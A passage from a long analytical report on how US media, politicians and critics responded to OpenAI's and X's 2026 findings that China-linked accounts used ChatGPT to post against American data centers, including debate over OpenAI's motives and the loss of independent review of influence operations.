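In its commentary on the report, the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, attacked Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to halt data center construction and had hosted Chinese scholars to discuss AI safety. AEI argued that China's covert efforts made Sanders's efforts "appear even more reprehensible". It went further than OpenAI by describing a "concerted effort" by Beijing to undermine American AI, but it also said the campaign "seems to have had little effect", which it called fortunate.

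A conservative writer could therefore report the campaigns' low reach and still make the argument about rivalry. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, also did both on the day OpenAI published its report. His statement, the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026), accuses the Chinese Communist Party of exploiting American openness, but acknowledges "legitimate questions about data centers" and says the campaigns received "no authentic engagement". That slightly overstates their failure, since OpenAI's report says only that they did not appear to have gained much authentic engagement.

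### Responses to X's announcement

By late August, X had become the main source, and the coverage largely omitted OpenAI's more cautious findings. The Washington Free Beacon did not mention OpenAI in its 28 August article, although some of the posts X displayed came from the June report. The Free Beacon did report that X had not indicated how many views the posts received.

The Free Beacon then wrote as though the number hardly mattered. When a Democratic pollster told The New York Times that the movement against data centers was organic, the Free Beacon replied that it was about as organic as "a made-in-China polyester pantsuit". Yet Lyman, the main expert in the same article, said that China was magnifying anger "in what is otherwise an organic opposition movement", which is much closer to OpenAI's description. The article also quotes Shaun Maguire, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia,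 who claimed that the negative sentiment "started with China", contrary to what Nimmo had said in June.

The Free Beacon's better argument was that the detected posts might be a small part of something larger, because if China was using X, it was probably using other platforms and perhaps working on other issues. It recalled that in 2024 the director of national intelligence, Avril Haines, reported that people tied to Iran's government had posed as activists online and given money to Gaza protesters. Investigators probably do miss some operations, and OpenAI had found plans to use Facebook. But Haines was reporting what American intelligence agencies had observed, including payments, and no agency has published anything similar about data centers. The possibility of undetected posts is a reason to keep looking, but not a basis for estimating how much of the opposition is Chinese.

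The article's most useful original reporting is a statement from David Higgins II, owner and publisher of the Southern Maryland Chronicle. X had identified an article about data centers on his website as one the fake accounts shared. Higgins said the Chronicle "has not paid for, authorized, or in any way arranged for promotion" of its work by the accounts. He said it had "no relationship with those accounts and no knowledge of who operates them", and could not control how other people, "including bad actors", shared what it published.

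His statement fits OpenAI's account, in which the operators posted their material next to links to genuine news stories. It also shows a problem with using the content that fake accounts share to trace opposition to data centers back to China. A reader who worried about electricity after reading the Chronicle would have been responding to an American local news site, whether or not someone in China had posted the same link. The Chronicle may be the Maryland outlet whose work one of the comic strips imitated, but Higgins did not address that.

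The Daily Wire's account of X's announcement was the least careful. Berrien's *X Smashes Massive Chinese Bot Army Targeting American Energy, AI Supremacy* described a "staggering" 200,000 fake accounts with a "targeted unit" at the center, but did not mention that the unit had 200 accounts. It said the bots had pushed "viral claims", but X had published no figures to support "viral", and the Clemson University researcher Darren Linvill, who looked for the posts, concluded that no real people had seen them. Berrien also went much further than X or OpenAI by writing that, according to experts, the bots were leading Maine and other states to ban new data centers. He named no expert who said this and gave no evidence that any Maine legislator had seen the posts.

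The article mentions OpenAI through Michael Lucci, who heads State Armor, a group that campaigns against Chinese influence in the states. Lucci accurately summarised what the company had documented, then described a broader effort to "manufacture opposition" to AI infrastructure. OpenAI had assumed that opposition already existed, writing of operators who "sought to exploit and amplify existing public concerns". Berrien cited a study of electricity prices to argue that those concerns were mistaken. In June the Daily Wire had offered a different explanation for the movement, linking a large Facebook group against data centers to Democratic operatives and organisations funded by George Soros.

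Fox was more restrained this time. Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* consists mostly of X's own words and, unlike the Daily Wire's article, gives the smaller number of accounts as well as the larger. It does not report how many people saw the posts. But it suggests that opposition to data centers is not limited to people misled by China, quoting Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, who had written that citizens "from across the political spectrum" were worried about large data centers because they distrusted the big technology companies.

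On 31 August RedState published *China Targets US Data Centers As Unions Fight Back* (Smith, 2026), introducing it with a line about "China-linked bots" and unions warning politicians that opposition could lead to job losses. This framing sets China against American workers and leaves no obvious place for the residents who fill town meetings.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, followed on 3 September with a commentary that had first appeared in The National Interest. *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?* (Owen, 2026) took the story of the ChatGPT comic strips from The New York Times and the claims about money from the Bitcoin Policy Institute. It cited neither X's announcement nor OpenAI's report. Owen said that "CCP-linked actors" had "aggressively amplified" opponents of data centers, and he did not mention how few people saw the comics. He conceded that Chinese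 propaganda would not derail the administration's AI plans, though he thought it could make them more costly.

Owen drew the harshest conclusion about opponents. He described a "noxious alliance" between Chinese entities and the far left, and asked officials to keep it in mind when they hear criticism of data centers. OpenAI reported no contact between the operators and any American group, so the comic strips are not evidence of an alliance. Owen also wanted state policymakers to learn to separate organic debate from narratives that "originate in or are fueled by Beijing". That would be difficult here because the operators took their message about power bills from American newspapers. Officials would ignore many constituents if they discounted every complaint that also appeared in a Chinese post.

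### Conservatives who rejected the foreign explanation

Owen's alliance with the far left is also hard to reconcile with the polls. Spotlight PA (2026) reported Gallup figures in which 63 percent of Republicans opposed building AI data centers locally, compared with 75 percent of Democrats. In other survey data, conservative Republicans were more opposed than moderate ones, by 53 percent to 44. Berger reports in *Fox personalities blame "far-left activists" and China for driving data center opposition* that Fox News's own June poll found a similar result, with 57 percent of Republicans against a data center in their area. Even some of the people blaming the left seemed aware of Republican opposition. On 6 July the Fox host Johnny "Joey" Jones complained that a candidate for governor of Wisconsin was using data centers to win over disenfranchised Trump voters, which would only work if those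 voters disliked data centers.

Resistance to the China theory had begun in May. The Washington Post, in an article available as RSN's *Amid Data Center Protests, a Billionaire and the Trump Administration*, reported that China hawks, conservatives aligned with the White House and Trump voters protesting against data centers were criticizing the claims. On Fox Business itself, host Dagen McDowell responded on 19 May to a report about activist networks by saying that "a lot of the opposition is grassroots". She pointed to small-town residents who learn about a project late and find they had no vote on it. Tucker Carlson told O'Leary that he was not an agent of the Chinese and just wanted to know where the water would come from. Podcaster Candace Owens sarcastically agreed that it "must be unnatural" for people to object to something that would affect their lives.

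*Data Center Gaslighting* (Dragu, 2026), published on 17 June in the right-wing magazine The New American, made the longest argument. It responded to the House letter and the Daily Wire's article about Soros, but did not discuss OpenAI's report, which had come out a week earlier. Dragu accepted that China has an interest in slowing American AI and that malevolent actors might be magnifying people's complaints, but he argued that the complaints came from experience. He described a man in Virginia who had moved his bed to the basement and padded his walls to escape the hum of a data center, and added, "China has nothing to do with that." These views were close to what Nimmo had told reporters. But Dragu then asked whether the real purpose of the data centers was "an inescapable digital prison for the world", and he had no better evidence for this than O'Leary had for his claim about Chinese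 cells.

Republican politicians were split as well. In August Senator Tommy Tuberville, the party's candidate for governor of Alabama, told a business conference that "we're getting a lot of negative propaganda from China", according to Alabama Daily News (2026). His Democratic opponent was campaigning for a one-year moratorium. In Iowa, by contrast, Zach Lahn criticised data center expansion and beat a Trump-backed candidate for the Republican nomination for governor.

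Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, is the most important dissenter because he had promoted his state as a center of AI development and then turned against the pace of construction. On 10 June, the day OpenAI published its report, he asked regulators to make sure that data centers did not pass the cost of new electrical infrastructure on to other customers. On 3 August, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) announced that no data center project could move forward until regulators had audited all those seeking a connection to the state's main grid.

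The day after X's announcement, Fox News asked Abbott whether China was driving the concerns about data centers. According to TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*, he agreed that China was trying to influence the debate but said of his restrictions, "I haven't done it because of anything said by China." He said he had listened to constituents. No governor would admit to having fallen for Chinese propaganda, so the denial is weak evidence by itself. But Abbott also gave a reason unrelated to China, which was that the projects he was looking at would need five times as much power as Texas can currently supply.

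## Press coverage and the irony of using ChatGPT against data centers

Technology sites were less interested than conservative outlets in the rivalry with China. Their reporters found it odd that the operators had used an American chatbot, which itself runs in data centers, to campaign against data centers. They also found it odd that the operators used false names to spread complaints that American newspapers were already printing from real people.

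### An American chatbot against American AI

In the conclusion to its report, OpenAI called it "ironic" that both sets of users had produced their content about American AI with American rather than Chinese models. Nimmo told reporters it was "particularly ironic". The games magazine PC Gamer quoted the passage from the conclusion in *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT*, and described the report as an allegation that OpenAI's "own tools are being deployed against it".

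OpenAI describes the irony in terms of nationality, but there is also a physical irony. ChatGPT runs in data centers, so generating each comic strip about electricity demand used a tiny amount of electricity.

The irony of using ChatGPT against data centers is easy to overstate, because people who want to reach Americans online usually end up using American products. Hardly anyone found it strange that the operators also posted their cartoons on X, whose owner, Elon Musk, has AI businesses that depend on data centers.

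### True stories under false names

Engadget's *OpenAI says fake accounts from China tried to turn Americans against data centers* focused more on the other irony. It called it "worth noting" that the fake accounts had linked to legitimate news stories, and observed that the campaigns addressed real issues that people were already discussing widely online. TechSpot staff writer midian182 made the same point in the headline of *OpenAI says China ran a covert campaign to turn Americans against data centers*, which ends with "but used facts that happen to be true".

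TechSpot also objected to OpenAI's statement that the posts were "claiming" that data centers raised electricity prices, replying that prices near data centers really were rising. The objection is partly fair. OpenAI used the same word for the posts about stolen ChatGPT data, but it called only those allegations "entirely false". It described the electricity posts as exploiting "existing public concerns" and did not say whether the concerns were justified, so a reader who knew nothing about electricity prices could not tell from the report whether the comic strips were accurate.

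Some reporters went further and called the posts disinformation. SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers* (2026) did so several times, but also said that the cartoons drew on "genuine reporting from a regional newspaper". In that case, they would be disinformation only if they distorted the newspaper's story, which SlashGear did not suggest. OpenAI's report does not use the word "disinformation". Nimmo's definition of an influence operation, which is based on hidden identity, fits these posts much better.

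PC Gamer made the opposite mistake by writing that OpenAI had admitted that much of the material came from legitimate reporting on data centers and on the effects of American tariffs. OpenAI said this only about the data center posts. Its chapter on Tech and Tariffs doesn't mention news reporting as a source for the cartoons of Trump.

In *Fake Chinese Accounts Are Reportedly Poisoning Americans' Stance On Data Centers*, the technology site BGR complained of "mixed messaging". It thought OpenAI's wording seemed to imply that the debate mattered less than China was suggesting. BGR did not quote that wording, and OpenAI had called the debate "legitimate" in the introduction to its report.

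Linking to true stories is less surprising than the headlines suggested. OpenAI noted that foreign influence operations have long attached themselves to local issues and sincere beliefs to build credibility. Using a newspaper article also saves work, because the operator only has to ask for a cartoon based on it. It makes the posts harder to catch as well, since a fact-checker who looked up the capacity auction would find that it had happened and that the link was real. The post would be deceptive only about who was behind it.

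### Why the operators did not use a Chinese model

Engadget asked why the operators had used ChatGPT "instead of, say, DeepSeek", a Chinese rival. OpenAI wrote that it was "not in a position to determine what drove this choice". It added that China's strategy for such operations emphasizes open-weight models run locally, as it had reported in February. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so no outside company sees the prompts.

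OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), describes a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help editing status reports on "cyber special operations", the user's term for covert campaigns against dissidents and foreign governments. According to one draft, the user's province had 300 operators. According to another, teams there had experimented with two Chinese language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm this.

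One episode in the February report shows how much OpenAI can miss. In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who is now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. Investigators searched the internet for a hashtag from the status report and found it on several platforms, next to memes that did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. The operators had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. If the user had not asked for help with the status report, OpenAI would have known only that ChatGPT had refused to help plan the campaign.

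The irony is partly a result of how OpenAI finds influence operations. It does so mainly by noticing what people do with ChatGPT, so the operators in its reports will nearly always be ones who used ChatGPT. If nine out of ten Chinese teams used Qwen, OpenAI would tend to catch the tenth, and reporters would then wonder why a Chinese team had chosen an American product.

OpenAI can detect some activity outside its own product. As far as it could tell, the X accounts that spread the false story about stolen user data had not posted any text from its models. Investigators linked them to the Tech and Tariffs group because they had repeatedly amplified that group's accounts, and accounts from both groups had once quoted the same post within a few hours of each other. But the investigators had two unusual advantages in this case, since they already knew of some ChatGPT users in the network and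 the false story was about OpenAI.

Even when OpenAI catches an operator, it may see only part of the work. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), the announcement of its February report, OpenAI warned that operators may use different models at different stages. In one case in that report, a user producing pro-Russian articles for African news sites asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini. The users who targeted data centers could have made more cartoons with other models, though OpenAI reported no sign that they did.

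OpenAI's reports therefore can't measure how much Chinese posting about data centers there is. Even if the total stayed the same, OpenAI could find more operations because more operators had started using ChatGPT, or fewer because banned users had moved to Qwen. The campaign reported in June was small, but the report can't show whether it was China's whole effort or part of a much larger one.

Social media companies and outside researchers are better placed to estimate the total, since they can look for suspicious accounts no matter which model wrote the posts. Before X's August announcement, Linvill, the Clemson researcher, told NPR, "We haven't found much," and said China's bots were not posting much about data centers.

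Nobody outside the operation knows why the users chose ChatGPT. A reader commenting under TechSpot's article admired their nerve in turning American AI "against itself" when they could have used Qwen. The users are at least as likely to have chosen ChatGPT because it could produce the English comments, captioned pictures, computer code and tidy worksheets they wanted. A private contractor might also have lacked the local models that the police teams were reportedly trying out.

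Using ChatGPT instead of Qwen probably made little difference to how the posts did, because the accounts that shared the cartoons had few or no followers. In a Russian-linked case from OpenAI's February report, one ChatGPT prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. An account with more than 600,000 followers got over 150,000 views for its tweet, while one with 827 followers got 57. OpenAI concluded that the size of the following probably mattered more than the use of AI.

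### Headlines that went further than OpenAI

Many headlines credited the posts with an effect that OpenAI had not found. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) is a mild example, because "fuel" implies that the accounts strengthened the pushback, whereas OpenAI had described an attempt. The article's first sentence corrected this by saying that the accounts "have sought to stir up local opposition". The Next Web also used "fuel" in its headline, but the line directly below said that the campaign had "limited reach".

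The South China Morning Post gave a Reuters story the headline *Chinese propagandists stoking dissent over Trump tariffs and data centres, OpenAI says* (2026). The story said that the propagandists had been "trying" to stir up opposition and that the effort appeared to have had little or no effect. The newspaper illustrated it with photographs of people protesting against a data center at the Utah State Capitol in May. The photographs were an obvious choice for a story about data centers, but under that headline they could suggest that the propaganda had brought the protesters there, although OpenAI reported no connection with anyone in Utah.

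SlashGear and BGR ran the least accurate headlines, although they published about a week after OpenAI did, when the lack of engagement was already known. BGR's headline described the accounts as "Poisoning Americans' Stance", but its article said the campaigns did not appear to have succeeded in steering opinion. SlashGear's headline said that OpenAI "Claims" the accounts "Make Americans Hate Data Centers". OpenAI had not claimed this, and SlashGear's own article reported that the campaigns "gained little traction". WIRED's earlier headline, "China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers", was much closer to what OpenAI had found.

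Other outlets were wrong about who was responsible. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Adds Fuel to Republican Drive to Label Anti-Data Center Movement* called the operators "State-backed Chinese hackers" in the line below its headline, but OpenAI described no hacking. "State-backed" is easier to defend because the contractor likely had government clients, though OpenAI did not tie these posts to any of them. Gizmodo correctly reported the campaign's minimal reach and quoted the line about government clients, but still referred to "nefarious hackers" in its last paragraph. It argued in the same paragraph that the concerns of data center opponents were legitimate, so it was not trying to discredit them.

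The headline by Nickel and colleagues said that "China launched" the campaign, and TechSpot's said that "China ran" it. Nickel and colleagues softened this to "likely behind" in their opening sentence, but OpenAI had made a different claim. It had said that the accounts likely originated in China and that their users likely worked for a private company there. Nimmo may have contributed to the confusion by telling reporters that this was "an influence operation from China", since "China" can mean the country or its government.

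Overseas Chinese Net, a Chinese-language news site, misread OpenAI in much the same way for the opposite purpose. Its headline accused OpenAI of slinging mud by saying that China was behind Americans' opposition to data centers. The article said OpenAI's only evidence was that the accounts used Chinese, but OpenAI had also cited the VPNs and the internal work reports. It also reported Nimmo's statement that there was no sign of a broad effect on public opinion, which hardly fits the headline.

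A few headlines were accurate. PC Gamer's ended with "(and that achieved basically nothing)", and its article explained that OpenAI was not blaming Chinese influence for the unpopularity of data centers. PC Gamer also predicted that politicians who favoured data centers would use such reports to support a story about foreign interference "regardless of their actual conclusions", and headlines like SlashGear's made that easier.

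Axios was careful at first but became less so. Its 5 June headline attributed the accusation against China with the words "AI groups claim". On 10 June it named OpenAI as the source and wrote that "China-linked operatives" had used ChatGPT "to influence" the debate, which describes an aim rather than an effect. After X's announcement in August, Axios ran the headline "China is secretly fueling America's data center rage", with no source or sign of doubt.

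Axios's August article was more cautious than its headline. It began with roughly 200 accounts from a "suspected" bot farm that had "tried" to influence Americans, and said the June campaigns had "failed to catch on". It described organic opposition as "very real" and quoted Jim Prosser, a former head of corporate communications at Twitter, who said that anything Greg Abbott and Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor of New York, could agree on was "probably not a Chinese psyop". But Axios also wrote that Chinese propaganda appeared to have "infiltrated American circles", so the article only partly corrected its headline. Without view counts from X, nobody could know whether the accounts had fueled anything.

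## Critics who doubted OpenAI's motives

Several critics pointed out over the summer that exaggerated headlines about Chinese propaganda are useful to anyone who wants to build data centers, and that OpenAI wants to build many. Most thought OpenAI had found something small that happened to suit its interests, and that readers should bear this in mind. Hardly any said it had made something up.

Soon after the report came out, Gizmodo called its findings a "convenient narrative" for developers who need more electricity and face resistance from people living nearby. If that resistance came from a foreign misinformation campaign, it wrote sarcastically, developers would have "a patriotic duty, even" to keep building. It also noted that on the day OpenAI published the report, Lee Zeldin, who runs the Environmental Protection Agency, had declined to set national rules for data centers and left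 the decisions to local governments. Local opponents' reputation therefore matters more, because they have to persuade local officials. Gizmodo accepted OpenAI's findings and agreed that AI companies should be on their guard, but it worried about what other people would do with the findings.

TechSpot attributed its suspicion to a hypothetical skeptic who "would argue" that OpenAI would want to portray dislike of data centers as a Chinese influence campaign, but OpenAI had not portrayed it that way. Bloomberg Law was more accurate in saying that OpenAI was "echoing recent rhetoric from others in the tech industry". OpenAI and the trade groups had addressed the same subject, although the trade groups had made much larger claims on much worse evidence.

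Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, made the broadest complaint. At the end of August, after X's announcement, he said that every report he had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centers came from a Big Tech company with a "vested interest" in their construction, according to TNW. He advised taking potentially political research "with a pinch of salt".

Woolley was speaking only of what he had seen, and there were exceptions. In July Alethea, a company that advises clients on digital risks, published a report on how Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media covered data centers. Alethea counted around 700 mentions between January and June, according to Roth (2026), in *Will reports of foreign influence campaigns be used to discredit valid criticisms*. But state media publish openly. Nearly all the detailed evidence on covert Chinese accounts posting about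 data centers does come from OpenAI and X, which both have a stake in data center construction.

In the same week that Woolley spoke, Jim Prosser, the former Twitter communications chief, told Axios that talk of a "Chinese psyop" was "worrying and frustrating". He described it as the new message Big Tech wants to use to change the conversation. He was criticizing the people around the *All-In* podcast and venture capitalists in Menlo Park with views on how somebody in Ohio should feel, and did not accuse OpenAI's investigators of anything.

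Andy Lee Roth, an editor at the media criticism group Project Censored, was more concerned about the effects of such reports than about companies' motives for publishing them. He expected people who promote AI to use a few foreign posts about data centers to attribute criticism of AI in general to foreign influence, including the complaint that AI systems perpetuate inequality. Alethea had produced no evidence of foreign involvement in that kind of criticism. Roth also feared that critics would censor themselves to avoid being called foreign agents. In his view, sensational coverage of Russian propaganda had similarly discredited legitimate American activism in the years after 2016.

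Roth gave no example of anyone who had kept quiet about data centers, and the opponents whom reporters quoted that summer did not seem intimidated. His other fear was more realistic. In its September commentary, the Heritage Foundation asked officials to remember a supposed alliance between China and the far left when they hear criticism of data centers, which is close to what he had predicted.

The harshest accusation came from Hu Dingkun (胡定坤, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. In *美国民众反对数据中心建设，这也怪中国？* (roughly, "Americans oppose data centers, and that's China's fault too?"), Hu wrote that American politicians and companies were smearing China without any substantive evidence, and grouped OpenAI's report with Senator Cotton's letter. Hu argued that companies in a hurry to build cannot calm the public by normal means, so they claim China is secretly behind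 the opposition and hope that some opponents will change their minds. Hu also quoted the American sociologist Tressie McMillan Cottom, who had said of OpenAI's report that someone was trying to paint dissent as un-American.

Hu was wrong about the lack of evidence, at least in OpenAI's case, since OpenAI had published screenshots and described the prompts behind them. Hu also cited WIRED's report that social media analysts at Graphika had found no organised foreign campaign, but left out the "two notable exceptions" in the same statement. One was a network of accounts that had AI-generated avatars and occasionally mentioned American technology companies. Hu did not mention that OpenAI itself thought the campaign had failed, which would have been the best point in the article. The article also appeared in a Chinese state newspaper, which has a vested interest in the matter.

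### An older version of the charge

People were suspicious of OpenAI's threat reports before the one on data centers. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, criticised the June 2025 report in *OpenAI Does a Sinophobia*, a post in the Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 newsletter. She was annoyed that an NPR story about Chinese covert operations had cited only Nimmo and OpenAI's own reports.

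Bender argued that presenting China as the enemy helps OpenAI's lobbying, because technology companies often say that regulation would make them lose to China. She also thought it drew attention away from OpenAI's responsibility for supplying the tool, and from harms closer to home, like fraud and chatbots that worsen mental health crises. Another concern is surveillance, because OpenAI reads what some users type and reports on it in the name of the national interest. That is a government's job, but OpenAI doesn't need a warrant and isn't accountable to voters.

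The complaint about surveillance applies well to the 2026 report. OpenAI knew about the plans for Facebook because the operators had uploaded their work reports to ChatGPT, and it has the same access to what everyone else enters into the product. Bender's complaint about the press applies less well, because many reporters in June 2026 did look for other sources. NPR itself asked Darren Linvill, the Clemson researcher, whether he had found anything similar.

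### "Outside agitators"

Opponents of data centers were objecting to being labeled foreign before OpenAI published its report on 10 June. Elena Schlossberg, the Northern Virginia activist, and Tim Donaghy of Greenpeace USA were answering the trade groups' claims on 5 June, so neither was commenting on OpenAI. Donaghy told Axios that blaming "outside agitators" was "lazy and insulting to the communities who are raising real concerns". Southern officials in the United States used the phrase "outside agitators" in the 1960s to dismiss civil rights protests. Schlossberg said the people who contacted her wanted help to stop "the industrialization of their communities".

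Some data center opponents felt that the authorities were treating them as suspects in more than one way. Will Bunch's 7 June column in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *You hate data centers*, discussed the talk of Chinese influence alongside a December alert from an intelligence centre hosted by the Philadelphia police. The alert warned that violent extremists were probably interested in attacking AI data centers, and officers were watching for vandalism and what the centre called "more disruptive First Amendment activity". Karen Feridun, who founded the Facebook group Pennsylvania Data Center Resistance, told Bunch, "The more they try to silence us, the louder we'll get." She was talking about the police, not China, but her comment helps explain why opponents reacted so badly to being linked to foreign influence.

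A week after OpenAI's report, Ben Green, who studies the social effects of technology at the University of Michigan, gave Fortune much the same answer as Schlossberg. In remarks republished by Hindi (2026) in *Green*, he said anyone who doubts the opposition should "just show up" where people are fighting data centers.

People who have sat through zoning meetings know that the neighbours who complain are real, which is good evidence against the idea that China manufactured the movement. It doesn't count against OpenAI's findings, because fake accounts can make the same complaints about electricity bills as real neighbours. The activists and OpenAI therefore disagree very little about the facts, but they differ over whether the fake accounts deserved a report.

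### What OpenAI stands to gain

OpenAI has a financial interest in US data center construction. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a plan with partners including SoftBank and Oracle to invest $500 billion in American data centers over four years. By February 2026 it was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030, according to CNBC. A moratorium on data centers in a state where it hopes to build would directly hinder these plans.

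OpenAI had also filed confidentially for an initial public offering on 8 June, two days before the report, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI files for IPO after Anthropic* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put the company's value at $852 billion. The money raised would pay for what Ghaffary and Lipschultz (2026) called "ambitious growth plans" in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI confidentially files for IPO, a week after Anthropic*. Local resistance to data centers could affect the share price. Axios wrote in August that several Wall Street banks had recently named political opposition as a risk to the entire AI sector. A company in this position would presumably like investors to think the opposition is shallow.

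OpenAI has not yet gone public, and in September it ruled out an IPO in 2026. The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) linked the decision to its chief executive's worries about safety. Estrada (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* that Altman said the company would not rush. The IPO is now planned for the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). In the meantime OpenAI is trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had hoped for $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors were less interested than it expected. So the financial motive remained after June, and if anything OpenAI now has to do more to persuade investors.

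OpenAI's political interest is harder to measure. In October 2025 it urged the White House to aim for 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity a year, and warned that China was adding power much faster. It was therefore citing the rivalry with China as a reason to build months before it reported on Chinese posts. Federal election records show that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI. The money was their own, and the fund focuses mainly on state AI laws rather than data centers.

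Other coverage concerned the industry as a whole. The Philadelphia Inquirer's column put spending on the 2026 midterms by Big Tech and its cryptocurrency allies at well over $300 million, without giving OpenAI's share. In early May, Semafor, citing WIRED, reported that a group backed by technology figures had paid influencers to make videos presenting China as a technological threat. NPR found that many of the wealthy people promoting the theory of Chinese funding had money in AI, directly or indirectly.

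### Does the motive matter?

A motive like this is a reason to check OpenAI's claims, but not to think they are false. Companies with something to gain are often right, and a company that runs a chatbot is sometimes the only one that can see how people misuse it.

OpenAI made several statements that went against its own interest. It disclosed how few people saw the posts, called the debate "legitimate", and sent Nimmo to play down the campaign to reporters. If it had set out to discredit opponents of data centers, it would presumably have hinted that the posts had influenced someone, or at least kept quiet about their small audience. People who doubted the China theory made good use of OpenAI's statements. WIRED quoted the finding of no meaningful breakout in its article on why China was not to blame. In August the blogger Andy Masley, in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful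 role* (Masley, 2026), linked to OpenAI's announcement as an example of "ineffective bot farms".

A determined sceptic could reply that OpenAI loses little by being modest on page 14, since most people read only the headline, and that the modesty makes the rest of the report more believable. This argument has some merit. Many headlines did exaggerate, several conservative outlets left out the low engagement altogether, and OpenAI's press staff could have predicted this. But a sceptic who takes both a bold report and a cautious one as signs of bad faith has stopped looking at the evidence, because no report OpenAI might have published could count in the company's favour.

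The timing looks worse than it is, because OpenAI had published threat reports in February, June and October 2025 and again in February 2026, and another was due in June. The report on Chinese interference still invited suspicion because it came out two days after OpenAI filed to sell shares. The Next Web called the moment convenient for OpenAI even without mentioning the filing.

Critics have a stronger case against OpenAI's choice of subject. The February 2026 report covered topics ranging from Japanese politics to pro-Russian articles for African news sites. The June report has two cases, both about American technology policy, and OpenAI was a victim in one of them. OpenAI did not say what else it had found in those months, so outsiders cannot tell whether it picked the most important cases or the ones most useful to itself. The language is also less neutral than the findings. OpenAI described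 AI infrastructure as "a foundation of US technological leadership, economic growth" and what it calls democratic AI. This argument for building data centers appears in the same paragraph as the concession that the posts had no meaningful reach. OpenAI filed the announcement under "Global Affairs", its heading for policy news, although it had done the same with the October 2025 threat report.

Outsiders have to take OpenAI's word for who ran the campaigns. Linvill later found some of the posts, but he could not check who was behind them without the prompts and work reports. OpenAI's interest should worry people most here, because "a contractor for the Chinese government" makes a far better story than "an unknown spammer", and only OpenAI has seen the evidence for it. Nothing suggests that OpenAI got this wrong, but someone with no shares to sell should have examined the evidence.

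### How outsiders used to check

In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, written in early September after X's announcement, Renée DiResta described how the Stanford Internet Observatory reviewed suspected influence operations while she worked there. A platform would investigate a suspicious network, remove the accounts, and then give the data to independent researchers and sometimes to the public. The researchers had no say in the removals. They examined what the accounts had done, whom they had impersonated, and whether anyone had paid attention. From 2019 to 2024, the Observatory published more than 70 of these analyses, including some on covert operations run by contractors linked to the Pentagon.

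The arrangement worked because each side had information the other lacked. A platform has IP addresses, login patterns and device details, which may show that a network operates from China but often don't show who runs it or whether the government ordered it. Researchers could follow the same operators across several platforms, and their findings didn't always support the platform's description. DiResta says an ominous-sounding campaign often turned out to have spent months "yelling into the void".

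Her main example is from October 2022, when Twitter gave researchers the posts of six fake networks aimed at the American midterm elections. Twitter had traced three to China and three to Iran. The Observatory and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab published their analysis on 1 November, less than a week later. The networks had produced 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333, about 84 percent, had no likes. The most successful tweet had 31,303 engagements, and one of the Iranian networks had attracted some attention. OpenAI and X did not give figures like these for the data center posts.

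Musk bought Twitter the day after the company released the data, and at first he shared a post promoting the analysis. According to DiResta, cooperation between platforms and researchers became "radioactive" within months. Republican investigators in Congress and the "Twitter Files", which drew on the company's internal documents, presented the contacts among platforms, academics and government agencies as a censorship scheme. By early 2024 X had largely left the network that companies used to share information about influence operations. The Observatory then found accounts still active on X that Meta had already identified, 81 of them linked to China.

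DiResta says political pressure closed the Observatory. Stanford denied this in 2024 and pointed to founding grants that were about to run out. DiResta is not a neutral witness, since she helped run the Observatory and critics made her one of their main targets. Both explanations could be true, because a centre under congressional investigation will find it harder to raise money.

Much of the anger was about the Election Integrity Partnership, which the Observatory had also started and which flagged posts for platforms to review during the 2020 election. People who object to academics flagging posts, especially Americans' posts, have an argument about free speech. It is difficult to see how that argument applies to studying a Chinese network the platform has already removed. But both kinds of work depended on the same people and contacts, and they ended together.

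DiResta thinks both OpenAI and X have "skin in the game" on data centers, and that in the past outsiders would have reviewed their data. She also finds it remarkable that X's announcement came nearly three months after OpenAI's report, since the two companies would once have been talking to each other. She trusts OpenAI's report more than X's announcement because OpenAI described the operators and their methods, while X gave little more than two numbers. She does not object to removing the accounts, because she considers failed operations "still worth disrupting".

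Reviving the system for X would be fairly simple, since the posts were already public. It would be harder for OpenAI. The company could easily publish a list of the X accounts it linked to the campaign, with how many posts they made and how many people saw them. But its evidence about the contractor is in private ChatGPT conversations, and letting researchers read those would add to the surveillance that Bender objected to. A few vetted reviewers could read the work reports with the names removed, which would at least give a second opinion on who the operators were.

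The State Department may want to resume some of this work. DiResta noticed that one of its contractors had just advertised for researchers who could map bot networks and work with universities. Those researchers would be working for an administration that wants the data centers built, so their findings would also call for the skepticism Woolley advised.

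## Steamfitters Local 602 and union warnings to candidates

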